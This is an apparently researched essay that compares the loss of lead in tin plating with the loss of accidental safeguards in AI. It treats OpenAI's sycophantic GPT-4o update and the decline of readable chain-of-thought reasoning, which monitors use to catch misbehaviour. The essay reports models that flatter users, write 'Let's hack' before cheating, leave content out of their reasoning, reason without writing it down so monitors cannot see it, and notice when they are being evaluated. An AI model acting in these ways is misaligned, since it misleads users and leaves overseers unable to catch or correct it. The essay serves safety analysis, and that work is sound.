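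This kind of loss can happen in many ways in AI training, because nobody builds a model's behavior part by part. A language model produces text by predicting one short piece at a time. Its developers first train it on an enormous collection of text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they adjust it by showing it good answers and by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers can't measure whatever keeps a model from flattering people the way a chemist can measure the lead in a finish, so they have to infer it from how the model behaves.

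### The update that made ChatGPT flatter people

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an updated version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this as a possible safety problem, since people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

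The update combined several changes, including better use of customers' feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

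A made-up example shows how changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.2 points toward flattery. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 1.8 points, and with any two it leads by 0.6. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6. Reinforcement learning favors whichever answer scores higher, so the training would now encourage flattery.

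Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. A small trial suggested that users liked the new version. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with deliberate misuse. None of the release tests measured flattery, although the company's guidelines for model behavior discourage it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

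Some of the expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its change of tone, but nobody listed flattery as a specific concern. OpenAI went with the favorable numbers over these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

The user trial was a particularly poor check on this update because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used for the new reward signal. A model trained to earn users' approval should score well on those ratings, just as a finish chosen because it solders well should pass a soldering test.

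The release reached everyone on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had realized that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had weakened a protection by adding things, not removing them, which is closer to diluting the lead in a finish than to leaving it out. The company does not say what its main reward signal measured or whether anyone had designed it to prevent flattery, so we can't tell whether the protection was accidental. The cause is also less certain than it is for tin. Researchers disagree about how lead suppresses whiskers, but they have plated tin with and without it and seen the difference. OpenAI does not mention retraining the model with one change left out, and says only that each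 change "may have played a part".

Afterward, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. These remedies address the failure directly, but OpenAI designed them for a fault it already knew about. Acting on testers' unease is the more general safeguard, because it does not require anyone to have thought of the right measurement in advance.

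### Reasoning that overseers can read

Written reasoning fits the pattern of an accidental safeguard better than the reward signal does. When a model works on a hard problem, it writes down intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, and reads them back. Developers adopted this method because it makes models much better at difficult problems (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

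Models' written reasoning also turned out to help with oversight. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor, a second program that reads the reasoning and flags signs of misbehavior so that someone can block or review the action. The group included researchers from three competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They point to experiments in which models that were about to cheat wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*.

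Reading models' reasoning has also helped people investigate incidents afterward. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without human direction. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist, told Kahn (2026) in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

A model may write its reasoning down out of habit or because it has to. The necessity comes from the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, which passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Information can only move up the stack. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack allows must leave the top as written text and start again at the bottom. If a problem needs S steps in a row and the stack allows L, then

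number of passes ≥ S / L

A problem with 10,000 consecutive steps would need at least 100 passes through a stack that allows 100 steps per pass, with something written down after every pass except the last. That writing would not have to be readable. Korbak and colleagues attribute its readability to pretraining on human language, after which models tend to use words in their ordinary senses.

AI systems could stop needing to write out their reasoning, or stop writing it clearly, for reasons unrelated to oversight. Korbak and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers might let the reasoning drift away from readable language if done at a large enough scale. Developers might reward shorter or more presentable reasoning, which could reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. They might also adopt a design that can do long calculations without writing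 anything.

However, lead stops whiskers from growing, whereas readable reasoning makes a model's misbehavior easier to catch without preventing it. Losing readable reasoning would be more like losing the microscope used to inspect the plating than like plating with pure tin.

### What has happened to readable reasoning since 2025

In September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique called recurrent depth, which runs some of the model's layers more than once. Kahn explains that this makes a model cheaper to run but leaves part of its reasoning unwritten. Some safety researchers worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since competitors could copy the technique and take it further.

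OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning legible. His main evidence, as Hashim reports it, was that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model. In the example above, doubling the steps in a stack from 100 to 200 would cut the minimum number of passes from 100 to 50, so the model would still have to write a good deal down. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to the stack's design.

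Measurements published since then support his forecast but weaken his reassurance about Astra. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, says Astra's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehavior than that of earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, found a larger change in what models can do without writing. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong mathematics competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models in the test had reached only about 6 minutes.

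That is nearly a sevenfold increase, more than one would expect from a modestly deeper stack. The comparison is only suggestive, because the minutes a student spends may not be proportional to steps of computation. But it agrees with the explanation that Jeffrey Wang and other OpenAI researchers proposed in November.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines two quantities that should make monitoring harder as they rise: how well a model reasons without writing, and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning. So did a lower perplexity after pretraining, which means that the model had become better at predicting text. The formula for perplexity is

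perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

where N is the number of pieces of text in the test and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Developers have always tried to lower this number, because it makes models better at almost everything. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both quantities imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but conclude that monitoring will become harder as models become more capable.

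draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link with pretraining and asks all the leading developers to publish their own figures. If the link holds, no developer needs to take a safeguard out for it to weaken. It weakens as a side effect of the progress that everyone in the industry is working toward. This is a serious difference from lead, which a plater could put back at little cost to the finish. Much of the protection here came from something models could not do, and restoring the old limit would mean giving up the improvement.

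AISI found that several properties that help monitors are weakening at the same time. In the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some had weakened faster than they expected. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The study did not measure how often models do this without being told. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

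Other ways of monitoring a model may make up for part of the loss. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that write out their reasoning with models that replace the text with a small number of internal numerical states. It tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint. Their success depended more on the kind of task, and on how much access they had to the model's internals, than on whether the model wrote its reasoning down. But reliance on a hint in a mathematics problem is much simpler to detect than a plan to sabotage a company's computers.

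### Harmless changes and accidental ones

Even small adjustments after pretraining can make a model's reasoning less useful to overseers. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, studied three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, which makes a model cheaper to run. Another had been trained against a monitor, and the third on artificial documents. The first most resembles the switch to lead-free solder, because the change had a harmless purpose.

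The researchers then tried to put the lost property back. They added a stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows it. In the language of information theory, the amount of information is

I = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, reasoning)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, measured in bits. Suppose a monitor that has seen only the question thinks an unsafe answer is as likely as a safe one. Its uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the reasoning makes the monitor 90% sure, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, so the reasoning carried 0.53 bits. Reasoning that leaves the uncertainty unchanged is useless to the monitor, however well it reads.

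Monitoring improved for all three models and for others whose reasoning had not been degraded. Most attempts to replace lead had less hopeful results. But *Monitorability Is Trainable* acknowledges in its conclusion that researchers still have to find out whether the gains last through further training and deliberate attempts at evasion, and whether they hold in models that need to write less and less. There is a similar doubt about the bismuth finishes that looked best in the laboratory, since their longest tests lasted a year.

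Another change to training was accidental. Developers often use other models as graders during reinforcement learning, and Korbak and colleagues had warned that grading a model's reasoning could make that reasoning less honest. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, describes how graders for some recent OpenAI models had access to the reasoning anyway. Anthropic had made the same mistake with several of its models. OpenAI investigated and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on how well the models' reasoning can be monitored, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed.

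The accident is more like the satellite relays, where the supplier did not follow the specification, than like the lead ban. OpenAI has since built a system that automatically detects this kind of training and has used it to search earlier runs, which serves the same purpose as X-raying incoming parts. Well-informed researchers had warned of a real risk, but in this instance the harm does not seem to have followed.

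### Where tin and trained models differ

The three main cases compare as follows:

| | Lead in tin finishes | The flattering update | Readable reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Mostly soldering; for some buyers, also whiskers | OpenAI does not say | Solving harder problems |
| Protection | Fewer whiskers | Less flattery | Misbehavior is easier to catch |
| What weakened it | A legal limit on lead | Added reward signals and other changes | Better pretraining, new designs, further training |
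| Reason for the change | Keeping lead out of waste | A more helpful chatbot | More capable and cheaper models |
| Did tests reveal the loss? | Only in part | No, though some testers were uneasy | Yes |
| When the fault appeared | After years, where it appeared at all | Within days | Harm from the loss not established |

In each of these cases, experts had described the risk in advance. Whisker specialists had described the likely trouble before the European law passed. Korbak and colleagues published their warning about readable reasoning 14 months before the argument over Astra. In May 2026, seven months before AISI published its measurements, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might weaken in *Loss of Oversight*. Foreseeing the risks was less of a problem than deciding what to do about them when they were hard to quantify.

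In AI, people who know about the risk are closer to the decision than they were in Brussels. The European lawmakers may never have heard of whiskers. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Pachocki, who leads research at the company that built Astra, helped write the 2025 warning. He is well placed to limit a risky technique, but his company's customers want cheaper and more capable models.

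AI developers can often reverse a change far more easily than platers could. OpenAI needed about a day to restore its earlier model, while component makers had converted their plating lines and had little reason to convert them back. OpenAI's reversal was especially easy because it ran ChatGPT on computers it controlled and the previous version was only slightly older. A developer that lets the public download a model cannot recall the copies, and a company that wanted the more readable reasoning of an earlier generation of models would have to accept that generation's weaker abilities.

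Lead-free electronics turned out better than many specialists feared. Similarly, AI reasoning could become less readable and little might go wrong, because other monitoring improves or because the models behave well. Yet a lack of reported harm is weak evidence of safety in either field. A tin whisker can vaporize as it causes a short, which removes the evidence. If readable reasoning is one of the main ways to discover that a model has misbehaved, losing it would also reduce the number of incidents discovered.

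The most common objection to the comparison would be that tin obeys fixed physical laws, while every training run produces a new system. The objection has considerable merit, because Bell Laboratories' observations from 1951 are still informative about tin, but a test of one model may not apply to its successor, as the jump from 6 minutes to 40 shows. In practice the difference is smaller, because a trace of copper in the plating bath can make supposedly identical finishes behave differently, and models show some regularities from one generation to the next, including the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning.

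A more troublesome difference is that a model can respond to being tested. In one test before its release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs, 凤凰网 reports. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. A test chamber may imitate an office poorly, but tin cannot detect that it is being tested. If a model acts differently under observation, even a perfect acceleration factor, which whisker researchers still lack, would not be enough to predict its behavior in use.

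Problems with AI systems can also appear much sooner than whiskers do. The flattery showed within a weekend, and a developer can run thousands of test conversations overnight. Other effects may take longer to appear. OpenAI mentioned emotional over-reliance among its concerns, and a person may take months to come to depend on a chatbot. A trial of a few days would miss that, just as a short storage test misses a whisker with a four-year incubation time.

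Finally, the law forced manufacturers to remove lead, but no law forced the changes to AI models described here. A closer parallel would be a law that made developers delete certain training data, for example to protect privacy or copyright. Its purpose would have nothing to do with how safely the model behaves, and it would affect every developer at about the same time. It could also make the old version illegal to run, so developers could not return to it, the remedy that worked in April 2025. In principle, a developer could measure the side effects by training two small models that differ only in whether their training included that data.

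### Which precautions carry over

Comparing the old and new versions in use is the practice that applies best to AI, and it should be much easier there. A carmaker would have to follow about 170,000 units of each kind for years to detect a doubling of a rare fault. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously flattering advice in one conversation per 1,000 and the new version does so in two. A developer would need about 23,500 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 500 million people use the service every week, one conversation each from fewer than one in 20,000 of them would be enough for each version.

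OpenAI's problem in April 2025 was that it counted the wrong thing, and probably not that its trial was too small. It needed to list what the old version did well, including things nobody had deliberately designed, and measure those in both versions. NASA learned more from opening accelerator pedals that still worked than it could have from any list of failures. AI companies could similarly have people read a random sample of conversations that nobody complained about, within privacy limits.

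Researchers have already proposed suitable ways to measure how readable a model's reasoning is. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers inexpensive measures of whether a reader can follow the written reasoning and how much of the reasoning behind the answer it contains. Another model does the scoring, so a developer could repeat the check after every significant change. These measures would catch a gradual decline in readability, but they are less suited to catching a model that deliberately leaves something out.

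Making changes in stages is also useful, but AI training has a complication that plating did not. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them, and the combination failed. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, because three changes can be combined in eight ways (counting none at all) and ten changes in 1,024. Training the full combination and then one version with each change left out needs far fewer versions, only 11 for ten changes. But if any two of three changes were enough to cause flattery, leaving out one at a time would not stop it, and none of the three would appear responsible.

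Releasing an update in stages limits the damage from problems that tests miss. OpenAI took two days to release the update to everyone and two more to recognize the problem. If it had given the update to 1% of its users for that weekend, about 5 million people would have received it instead of 500 million. This assumes that someone would have noticed the problem, which is uncertain because the company had already misread one small trial.

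Keeping the old version was the decisive precaution in April 2025. Korbak and colleagues recommend something similar during training. If a model's reasoning becomes less readable, developers could go back to an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the decline. They also say a developer might reasonably accept slightly weaker monitoring if supervising the reasoning directly made the model much better behaved. European lawmakers faced a similar choice between lead, a known poison, and an uncertain reliability problem, though they never weighed the two separately for the thin finishes.

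Exemptions carry over least well to AI. The exemption for fine-pitch finishes came too late to influence component makers. Military and aerospace buyers could still legally buy leaded parts but lost most of their suppliers. A hospital or bank that preferred an older model with more readable reasoning would likewise depend on a developer willing to keep running it. If every developer moved to designs that don't write out their reasoning, permission to use other designs would not help much. The researchers who objected to Astra as a precedent worried about this kind of market-wide shift.

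A rule that sets different requirements for different uses would be more practical than granting exemptions later. The aerospace standard controls pure tin more strictly where a failure would do more harm. Developers could likewise require readable reasoning from agents that control important systems and accept less of it from a program that suggests recipes. OpenAI already describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use. If monitorability falls, the argument should weaken first for the most dangerous uses.

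Korbak and colleagues also asked developers to publish measurements of monitorability and consider them in release decisions. Constantin reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file that kind of report with the AI Office, which oversees such models. The lead exemptions show how much depends on what officials do with such a filing. The Commission knew the whisker argument, but the law made exemptions depend only on whether a substitute existed. A filing on monitorability will influence a release only if someone has decided beforehand how large a decline is too large.
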